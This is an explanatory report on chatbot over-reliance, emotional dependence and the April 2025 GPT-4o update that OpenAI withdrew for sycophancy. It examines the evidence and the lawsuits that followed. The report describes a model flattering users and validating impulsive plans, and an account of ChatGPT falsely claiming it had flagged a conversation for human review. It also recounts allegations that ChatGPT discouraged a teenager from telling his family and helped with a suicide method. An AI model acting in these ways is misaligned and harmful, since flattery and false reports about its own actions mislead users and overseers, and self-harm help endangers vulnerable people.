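Warm replies were shorter, and shorter replies were slightly more likely to be wrong, but the error rate still rose by 7 points after adjusting for length. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so refusal tests would not have revealed the problem either. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also tended to lower accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

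All five models date from 2024. Commercial developers also use more elaborate training than the paper did, which might preserve accuracy better. The result is best read as a reason to test every change to a model's personality for factual errors.

If users accept 80% of wrong answers, as in the invented example, an extra 7.4 errors per 100 answers would lead them to accept about six more errors. This assumes that warmth doesn't change how readily people accept an answer, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly tone alone did not affect how people judged their own conduct.

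### Health advice

A wrong answer about symptoms can lead someone who should be in hospital to stay at home. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional.

The largest test of how well this works is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 adults in Britain one or two of ten scenarios in which a patient has to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+ as often as they liked, while a control group used a source of their choice. Participants chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered, and the researchers compared both with doctors' answers.

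The chatbots do well on medical exams, but the people using them did no better than those who searched online or relied on their own judgement. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often left out important details or got them wrong, and that the models sometimes gave misleading information. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients had predicted these problems.

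This experiment measures more than over-reliance, because a participant could fail by following bad advice, ignoring good advice, or never giving the chatbot the information it needed. That breadth is useful for a launch decision, since the patient is harmed in each case, but a developer can't tell from the results which fault to fix. The three models are from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions.

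Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a more recent product, OpenAI's health service ChatGPT Health, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 case descriptions and compared its advice with answers that doctors had agreed on. In 51.6% of clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the doctors did. *CARE-Bench* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended more care than was needed in 64.8% of the cases that could be managed at home. No patients took part, so the test did not measure how many people would have followed the advice.

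Evidence conflicts on whether people notice bad medical advice. In *But it sounded confident*, a July 2026 study of chatbot advice, participants' trust ratings were about two points lower for inaccurate advice than for accurate advice. Neither age nor self-rated health literacy was significantly associated with trust. But *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites MIT research in which patents often trusted AI recommendations over doctors' even when the AI was demonstrably wrong. It also mentions a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromide poisoning after following advice on eating less salt. The findings may conflict because the errors differed, as people presumably notice wrong advice more easily when it sounds odd.

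### Expressed doubt, sources and other remedies

If information about the model's uncertainty is available, an obvious remedy is to express it in the answer. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In these ratings, people's confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing data, so it does not show that a live product would do as well.

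The wording did not lead participants to choose better answers. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know the right one. In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, however, doubt expressed in the first person did lead to more correct answers. Expressing doubt probably helps most when the user can check another source, as the driver who wanted to appeal against her parking fine could have done by reading the back of the notice.

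Some displays of uncertainty backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared marking uncertainty at three levels of detail. Marks on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more but did not help them detect errors. Marks on the relations stated in an answer made people less confident in their own final answers, but they also clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking. A single mark for the whole answer also lowered people's confidence.

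*PaperTrail* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and gives a more favourable account of some of these methods. Word-level marks reduced over-reliance in one experiment, but they often slowed people down and did not reliably help them accept right answers. Simple disclaimers that stay on the screen were sometimes effective, which is a reason not to dismiss warning labels altogether. Explanations tended to make people accept right and wrong answers alike. Sources that users could check worked better, reducing reliance on wrong answers and supporting reliance on right ones.

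These results conflict partly because the experiments used different tasks and displays, so a developer can't assume that a published remedy will work in its own product. Showing sources has worked most reliably so far, but sources help only if people open them. A chatbot can also attach a source to nonsense, as LaMDA did when it added a homework-help link to an absurd sum.

### Why accuracy benchmarks miss over-trust

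An accuracy benchmark puts questions to a model and counts the right answers. No user takes part, so the score can't include anyone's decision to believe or check. The number of wrong answers that people accept depends on both:

$$\text{accepted errors per 100 answers} = 100 \times (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{over-reliance}$$

Suppose a group of careful users checks most answers from a mediocre model. A much better model replaces it, and after a few weeks of good answers they stop checking. With invented numbers:

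| Situation | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Accepted errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, careful users | 70% | 20% | 6 |
| New model, users still careful | 90% | 20% | 2 |
| New model, users stop checking | 90% | 90% | 9 |

The benchmark score rises from 70% to 90% in both of the last two rows. But if users stop checking, they end up with more false beliefs than they had with the worse model. This happens whenever over-reliance grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In the table, the error rate falls to a third of its earlier value while over-reliance grows by a factor of 4.5.

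The effect is limited because over-reliance can't exceed 100%. In the earlier example, users already accepted 24 wrong answers out of 100. If a model makes only ten errors, they can't accept more than ten, however careless they become. The danger is therefore greatest for people who check carefully now, such as doctors and programmers, and smaller for those who already believe nearly everything. Each user may be right to check less when errors become rare, since checking takes time, but the remaining errors are as harmful as before and people are less prepared for them.

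Some indirect evidence suggests that users behave this way. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews earlier work in which telling people how accurate a system was could make them rely on it more. It also describes a finding that people respond much more to whether a chatbot's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct. If a better model gave the same wrong answer every time, users would lose one of the few clues they use to spot errors. None of the experiments described here followed the same people from a weaker model to a stronger one, so the size of the effect is unknown.

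### What a developer could test before launch

The most direct test is to give people answers that the developer knows to be right or wrong and record which ones they accept. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study that used this test on health professionals, mostly nurses. Participants accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation for each of 21 fictional patients and rated how much they trusted it. Their decisions measure both over-reliance (accepting wrong recommendations) and under-reliance (rejecting right ones). A trust questionnaire such as TAIGHA is quicker, but people may follow advice they say they distrust, as Cheng and colleagues found when they labelled replies as coming from an AI.

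Paying participants for such experiments costs little. Steyvers and colleagues paid most of their 301 participants $8 and the rest $5, about $2,100 in total. The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues cost $3,200 for the 800 people in the final sample, plus smaller payments to those who did not qualify.

A developer might compare its current chatbot with a candidate version by recruiting 400 people to test each. If each person spent half an hour judging 20 answers, six of them wrong, at $12 an hour, the participants would cost $4,800 before the recruitment platform's fees. If individual acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the test would measure the difference between the two versions to within about 3.5 points. Paying staff to write the questions and check the answers would cost more than paying the participants, and the test might delay a launch by a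 week or two.

Tests without participants cost even less. Cheng and colleagues have published their advice questions and automatic scoring method, and Ibrahim and colleagues took their questions from existing benchmarks. A team could rerun both sets whenever it changed a model's personality, adding sad messages and mistaken beliefs to the factual questions. These tests would show whether the model had become more flattering or less accurate, but not how users would respond.

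Large user studies are also practical. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 adults through the Google Health App. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians judged the conversations, and participants reported how prepared, confident and satisfied they felt and whether they would use the tool again. Flattery can raise ratings like these, so they can't rule out over-trust. A trial with the same recruitment could measure over-trust directly by including a few deliberate errors and correcting them at the end of the session.

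The proposed test would probably underestimate over-reliance in daily life. Participants who see six wrong answers in 20 may grow suspicious, whereas a customer who sees one error a month has little reason to. Participants also know they are in a study and have nothing at stake. A customer in a hurry may check answers less than they do, though one with a frightening symptom may check more.

Records of real use can fill part of this gap after a limited release. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people did three everyday tasks with a chatbot seeded with plausible falsehoods. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip reading the task first. Some accepted false statements even after hesitating. A developer can count copied paragraphs without knowing which answers were wrong, but satisfied users also copy correct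 answers.

A half-hour session will miss emotional dependence and any use that the developer didn't think to include. Results from panels of English-speaking adults are also weak evidence about teenagers or people in other countries. The developer would still have to decide in advance which result should stop the launch. Over-reliance of 80% might be tolerable for film recommendations and far too high for drug doses, and none of these studies proposes a limit for either.

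## The OpenAI and MIT study of emotional reliance

In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for emotional reliance in real ChatGPT conversations and in a four-week trial.

### A voice that sounded human

In a May 2024 livestream, OpenAI demonstrated advanced voice mode, in which a single model listens to speech and answers aloud in real time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported that the voice sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious during the demonstration that OpenAI cut the sound. Outside testers with early access said "thank you" to the chatbot more often, and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

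OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's risks and testing, quotes a similar remark: "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought such remarks seemed harmless but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. It warned that a humanlike voice could make false statements more convincing and lead to "increasingly miscalibrated trust". It also thought people who talked to the model might need less human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. The card's passage on emotional reliance contains no measurements. OpenAI promised further study there but released the voice mode before that study began.

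Some OpenAI employees had worried about emotional reliance long before this. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using an OpenAI model, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do as they liked, but OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Even so, OpenAI had never studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT before the work with MIT.

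### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both parts of the study. In the first, the researchers ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. Each classifier is a prompt that has a language model answer one question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey" or "sweetie". Five broad classifiers check for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, and possible dependence. Twenty narrower ones run only if a related broad one finds something. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations, so the researchers could check the classifiers only against a small set of internal examples.

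The researchers followed people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of advanced voice mode on at least one day, and compared them with a random sample of voice users. Even among the about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, most triggered a typical classifier for emotional content in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Emotional content mostly stayed level or declined over time, but it rose for a small group.

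An average over all users can hide such a group. If one user in 100 goes from no emotional conversations to half, and nobody else changes, the average share of emotional conversations rises by only half a percentage point.

In November 2024, 4,076 users also answered a short survey, 1,743 of them heavy users. Heavy users and the others gave broadly similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, though few people in either group saw it as a friend. Among the roughly 400 people whose survey answers could be compared with classifier results, those who called ChatGPT a friend showed affection and sought support in more of their conversations, which suggests that the classifiers detect something real. The respondents may not be representative of all users, because people chose whether to answer and the survey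 appeared only on the website, while advanced voice mode was at first available only on phones.

### The four-week trial

For the second part, the researchers recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch, a platform for paid participants, and 981 completed the study. Participants agreed to use a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100 at the end. The researchers registered their questions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

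The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of ChatGPT: text only, a voice with a neutral, professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging personality than usual. They also randomly assigned people to discuss a personal topic each day, such as a treasured memory, a practical one, such as learning to budget, or anything they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

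Questionnaires measured four outcomes, with each score an average over several questions:

| Outcome | Scale | Range | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | 1 to 4 | Start of the study |
| Socialising with people | LSNS-6 | 0 to 5 | Start of the study |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9 | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use of ChatGPT | PCUS | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so the results leave out any earlier changes. They also cover only the 39% of recruits who finished. If people who became uneasy about their use tended to drop out, the trial would make ChatGPT look safer than it was.

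On average, participants ended the month less lonely but socialising less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. For example, participants may have signed up when they felt unusually lonely and then recovered on their own.

### Voice was not the main driver

Phang and colleagues had expected a humanlike voice to encourage emotional use. In an early sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most of their classifiers for emotional cues flagged voice chats 3 to 10 times as often as text chats. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users did not clearly show more emotion than text users. The researchers concluded that people looking for an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

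The published results on well-being have changed since March 2025. The researchers first reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. A revised version of the trial paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effect of either the voice or the type of conversation on any of the four outcomes.

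The first comparison was between people who had talked for equally long, but the voice itself may affect how long people talk. Among the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. If an engaging voice harmed people only by keeping them talking, this comparison would hide the harm. Comparing the groups as assigned avoids this problem but can still miss small effects. Participants with a voice could also type, which made the groups more alike.

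The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect of voice on the average person within a month. It provides little evidence about the few people who become strongly attached to a voice they chose, because the study assigned each participant one of two voices.

### Whether heavy use caused the harm

Participants who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people, and reported more dependence and problematic use. The changes in socialising, dependence and problematic use were statistically significant among the top deciles of users by time spent.

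More time spent went with a larger decline in socialising, but the link was modest. The correlation was −0.217, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one, so differences in use account for about 5% of the variation in how people's socialising changed (0.217 squared is 0.047). Even "heavy" use in the study was light by everyday standards. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, compared with the two hours that Character.AI claimed for its users in 2023.

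The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not the amount of use, so the trial cannot show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. One alternative is reverse causation, in which worse outcomes lead to heavier use. Suppose Maria and Tom start the trial with the same scores and see friends equally often. In the second week Maria's closest friend moves abroad, so she goes out less and spends her free evenings talking to ChatGPT. Tom's life doesn't change. By the end, Maria has used ChatGPT more than Tom and socialises less, but ChatGPT did not reduce her social life and may even have made the month easier for her.

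A simpler version of this objection is that isolated people used ChatGPT more from the start. The figures from Phang and colleagues count against that as the main explanation for the decline in socialising. People who socialised less at the outset did use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). But they also tended to socialise a little more by the end, probably because extreme scores tend to drift back towards the average. The correlation between starting level and change was −0.069. Starting isolation alone would therefore produce a correlation between use and change of about

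$$(-0.09) \times (-0.069) \approx +0.006$$

This is tiny and has the wrong sign, so it can't explain −0.217. It doesn't rule out Maria's case, because her circumstances changed after the first questionnaire. It also doesn't rule out a lasting trait that the questionnaires missed, such as a tendency to withdraw under stress.

Both explanations can be true. Maria might turn to ChatGPT because she is lonely, find it easier than meeting new people, and then stay lonely longer. Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it reported more dependence and problematic use. Here too, the trust may have led to the dependence, or the other way around.

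To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use. They could ask a random half of the volunteers to accept a daily limit, then compare the two halves, including anyone who broke the limit. Maria would be equally likely to land in either half. Setting a limit is easier to justify than asking people to use more of something that may harm them. Microsoft and Character.AI both limited chat, but for all the affected users at once, which left no similar group for comparison. Phang and colleagues argue that people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, which would rule out running this one as a hidden A/B test.

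If heavy use is harmful, a developer should shorten sessions or remove features that prolong them. If it is mostly a symptom of distress, a strict limit could take away some people's comfort, and helping them find human support would do more good. In either case, a sharp rise in someone's use is a reason to check whether they are all right.

### Later research and the people it misses

In October 2026, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) reported on a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. The researchers linked emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worse psychiatric symptoms, harmful advice, self-harm and suicide. They considered general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as well as companion apps, and acknowledged possible benefits, including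 short-term relief from loneliness. Dupré's headline says that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, but the article describes a link between such harm and extensive use. The weaker wording is safer because the paper brought together existing research and did not report a new experiment.

Chung (2026) examined news reports of psychiatric harm connected with generative AI. Most concerned severe outcomes, especially suicides of young people, and they often described intense use by someone already vulnerable. Chung notes that such reports cannot establish causes. They also cannot show how common the harm is, because journalists rarely write about someone who talked to a chatbot for hours and was not harmed.

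In this research, as in the OpenAI and MIT study, the trouble is concentrated among intensive users. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes the risks as greater when people rely on a chatbot heavily or exclusively, or have nobody else to turn to. But a trial with 981 people is too small to measure rare tragedies, and news reports cover little besides those tragedies. Both would probably miss someone who gradually stops calling her sister over a year.

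The study's most obvious gap is teenagers. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers and around half of adults used chatbots. The largest age group in the trial was 31 to 40, and Phang and colleagues did not directly study people especially vulnerable to emotional reliance. Sewell Setzer was 14 and had used Character.AI for about ten months when he died, so his age and length of use were both far outside what the trial could cover. The platform analysis also left out non-English conversations, and its main comparison covered only voice mode users.

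### What a month-long study can do for a launch

OpenAI wrote on 2 May 2025 that its research on emotional reliance had not "yet become part of the deployment process". By then the study had been public for more than a month. The company could use the study's classifiers to look for emotional reliance, but it didn't have to run them before a launch, and their results could not stop a launch.

Part of the difficulty is that results arrive slowly compared with releases. About ten months passed between the voice demonstration and the published results. In the year to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, or about one every ten weeks, so a full trial of each update would often have ended after the next one was released. Phang and colleagues also acknowledge that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes to appear, so even a reassuring result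 would cover only the first month of use.

Detecting rare harm would also require a much larger trial. Suppose a new version seriously harms one user in 1,000 within a month. A trial of 981 people who all used that version would have a 37% chance of finding no cases. If serious harm already affected one user in 1,000 and a new version doubled that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard. At $100 each, the participants would cost $4.7 million. A large developer could afford one such trial, but could not run one for every update.

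Automatic classifiers are much faster. A developer could run them on conversations from a small release within days and compare the heaviest tenth of users on the old and new versions. However, Fang and colleagues found in the trial that the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across the assigned conditions, but well-being did not differ significantly. A version that produces more affectionate conversations may therefore do no measurable harm within a month, and a version that produces fewer is not necessarily safe. Classifiers are more convincing for finding users who may need help, since their results matched what people said about themselves in the survey.

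Simulated conversations are another quick test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the MIT laboratory later used conversations that mimicked mental health crises to compare GPT-5 with its predecessor. GPT-5 did significantly better, but it still had trouble responding to users who felt addicted to chatbots. Developers can run such a test before anyone uses a new version, but it examines only the chatbot's replies, as do other tests without participants.

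A month-long trial would be more useful as part of a staged release. OpenAI could have offered the voice mode first to volunteers who agreed to fill in questionnaires, delayed the next stage if dependence among the heaviest users rose past a set level, and kept following the volunteers after the wider release.

Heavy use is the study's main warning sign, but frequent use is also a commercial goal. Since early 2023, ChatGPT's product team had tracked how often people used it, and by April 2025 the share who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

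## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used daily return rates to help choose which version of GPT-4o to release in April 2025. Employees responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to the version it chose, and OpenAI withdrew it within five days. OpenAI acknowledged that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

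### How thumbs-up clicks can favour flattery

OpenAI's engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They wanted ChatGPT to make better use of user feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

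An invented example shows how this can happen. A woman with two months' savings asks whether to quit her job and sell candles online. A candid reply advises her to keep the job and try a few weekend markets. A flattering reply tells her that her passion will carry her through. The main reward signal gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9, because people tend to click on replies that please them. Suppose engineers also add another new signal that happens to give the same scores as the thumbs signal. The total reward is a weighted sum:

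$$R = w_{\text{main}}\,r_{\text{main}} + w_{\text{thumbs}}\,r_{\text{thumbs}} + w_{\text{other}}\,r_{\text{other}}$$

| Weights | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Main 0.75, one new signal 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.60 |
| Main 0.50, two new signals 0.25 each | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply scores highest only when both new signals are added, so an engineer who tests them one at a time finds nothing wrong. Training repeats this comparison over many prompts, so even a narrow lead can change how the model usually talks.

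The main signal favours candour by 0.3 and the new signals favour flattery by 0.4. Flattery therefore wins once the new signals' combined weight $w$ passes

$$w > \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.4} \approx 0.43$$

The more users like flattery, the less weight it takes.

OpenAI has not said that the other changes were reward signals, and they may have worked differently. The company found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* went further, stating that memory had made the problem worse.

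Users also rate advice before they know whether it was good. The candle seller can click thumbs-up within seconds, but she may need months to find out. In its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs feedback this way for the first time, since it had been collecting it for a couple of years. But in its first explanation, OpenAI described this feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. Perhaps the feedback had influenced training less directly before April.

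### What the checks showed

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, described how OpenAI chose among many versions of the update. It narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then tried those on some users. The standout was a version that staff came to call HH. The two accounts together give these results:

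| Check | Result for HH |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, especially those of behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily |
| Expert testing | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Deployment test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none |

The good A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because thumbs-up clicks were used in both the training and the test. Flattery could also inflate a measure of daily return, since participants in laboratory experiments said they were more willing to return to a flattering chatbot.

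The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The accounts differ on how clearly the experts objected. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users too much. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy internally but never recorded it as a formal finding. In that case, OpenAI's phrase "slightly off" understates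 what its specialists had noticed.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good test results. The company released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account identifies who made the final decision.

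OpenAI had a reasonable case for launching the update. A few employees' taste is a poor guide to what hundreds of millions of people want, and a company that let its staff veto every popular change would often be wrong.

But the specialists' complaint was specific enough to check. Staff could have given the old and new versions a hundred bad business plans and counted how often each praised them. Neither account mentions a deadline, and OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so a week's delay would probably have done it little harm. By the calculation used for the launches of 2022 and 2023, launching immediately would have gained OpenAI barely more than waiting, so even a small reduction in risk would have justified the delay.

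Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the "vibe checks". That seems right for this launch, but always trusting the experts would create a similar problem, because the Model Behavior team had itself spent years making ChatGPT warmer. When the experts and the test results disagreed, OpenAI had good reason to run another test before deciding which to believe.

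### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman posted on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Some users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses.

These complaints seem to contradict the A/B test. Perhaps flattery is easier to recognise when people compare their conversations. A user who sees only her own conversation may believe that her idea is unusually good. Once thousands of people post screenshots, she can see that ChatGPT praises almost everyone. The people who complained may also have differed from those in the test, since they were OpenAI's most vocal users.

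By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which can alter its behaviour without retraining. On Monday 28 April, staff gathered in a "war room" to find the cause, and the company began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours and ended on 29 April.

The rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI told the public that this version was more balanced. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

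GPT-4o's updates combined gains in ability with changes in personality, so rolling back far enough to remove the flattery would also have removed the gains. Releasing the two kinds of change separately would have made a full rollback less damaging, although it may not always be possible to separate them in training.

### OpenAI's promises

In its two explanations, OpenAI promised several changes:

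- It would treat problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process.
- In some cases it would offer an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and to users' long-term satisfaction.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.
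- It would let users choose among several personalities.

On the last promise, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that by late November 2025 customers could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". A drawback of using choice to remedy sycophancy is that the people who most enjoy flattery can select the friendliest version.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that work on sycophancy tests was already under way in April and that OpenAI concluded it had to go faster. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. This suggests that OpenAI acted on the problem, but it doesn't prove that the company would have withheld a worse model.

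If OpenAI blocked an update because staff disliked its behaviour, even though users had liked it in an A/B test, it would clearly be keeping its promise. Outsiders would learn of this only if the company or an employee disclosed it. OpenAI committed itself to acting on "qualitative signals" but didn't say what score or whose objection would be enough, so the same managers could hear the same objection and again decide that it wasn't serious enough. The alpha phase is also hard to hold OpenAI to, because the company promised it only "in some cases" and could skip it for any update.

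Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would help only if OpenAI measured it well. Return rates cover a longer period than a click, and HH did well on those too. OpenAI could measure it better by asking people weeks later whether the advice had turned out to be good.

### Crises among users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

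In March, before OpenAI released HH, Altman and other leaders got emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). They were longer than all seven Harry Potter books, and OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's side of the conversation.

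Brooks believed it for nearly a month. When he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, it told him it had marked the exchange for human review. It could not do this, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to customer support, which sent generic replies, including one that encouraged him to click thumbs-down on bad responses.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT periodically suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical help with the method.

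His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Fortune (2025) reported the family's allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described a related argument that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

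OpenAI replied in November that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The 100 referrals support both sides. ChatGPT often gave the response that a safety test would look for, but the referrals also suggest that it repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

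The case has moved slowly. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with 11 others to be handled together, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order put their case on hold until a judge took charge of the whole group. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had taken charge and approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

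In October, lawyers filed four more private suits that they expected to join the group. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI the same week. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and make them dependent.

The history of HH supports only part of that claim. A preference for models that people return to did help a flattering version win, but OpenAI had not set out to make it flattering and withdrew it within days. The Raines' negligence claims depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, not on its intent, so the specialists' objection and the missing test matter more to those claims.

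### Why the April update cannot explain all the harm

Adam Raine died 13 days before OpenAI began releasing HH, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Allan Brooks's delusions and three deaths that have led to lawsuits came after OpenAI rolled the update back.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. His estate's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026, a federal judge let the lawsuit continue alongside a state case over his mother's death, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

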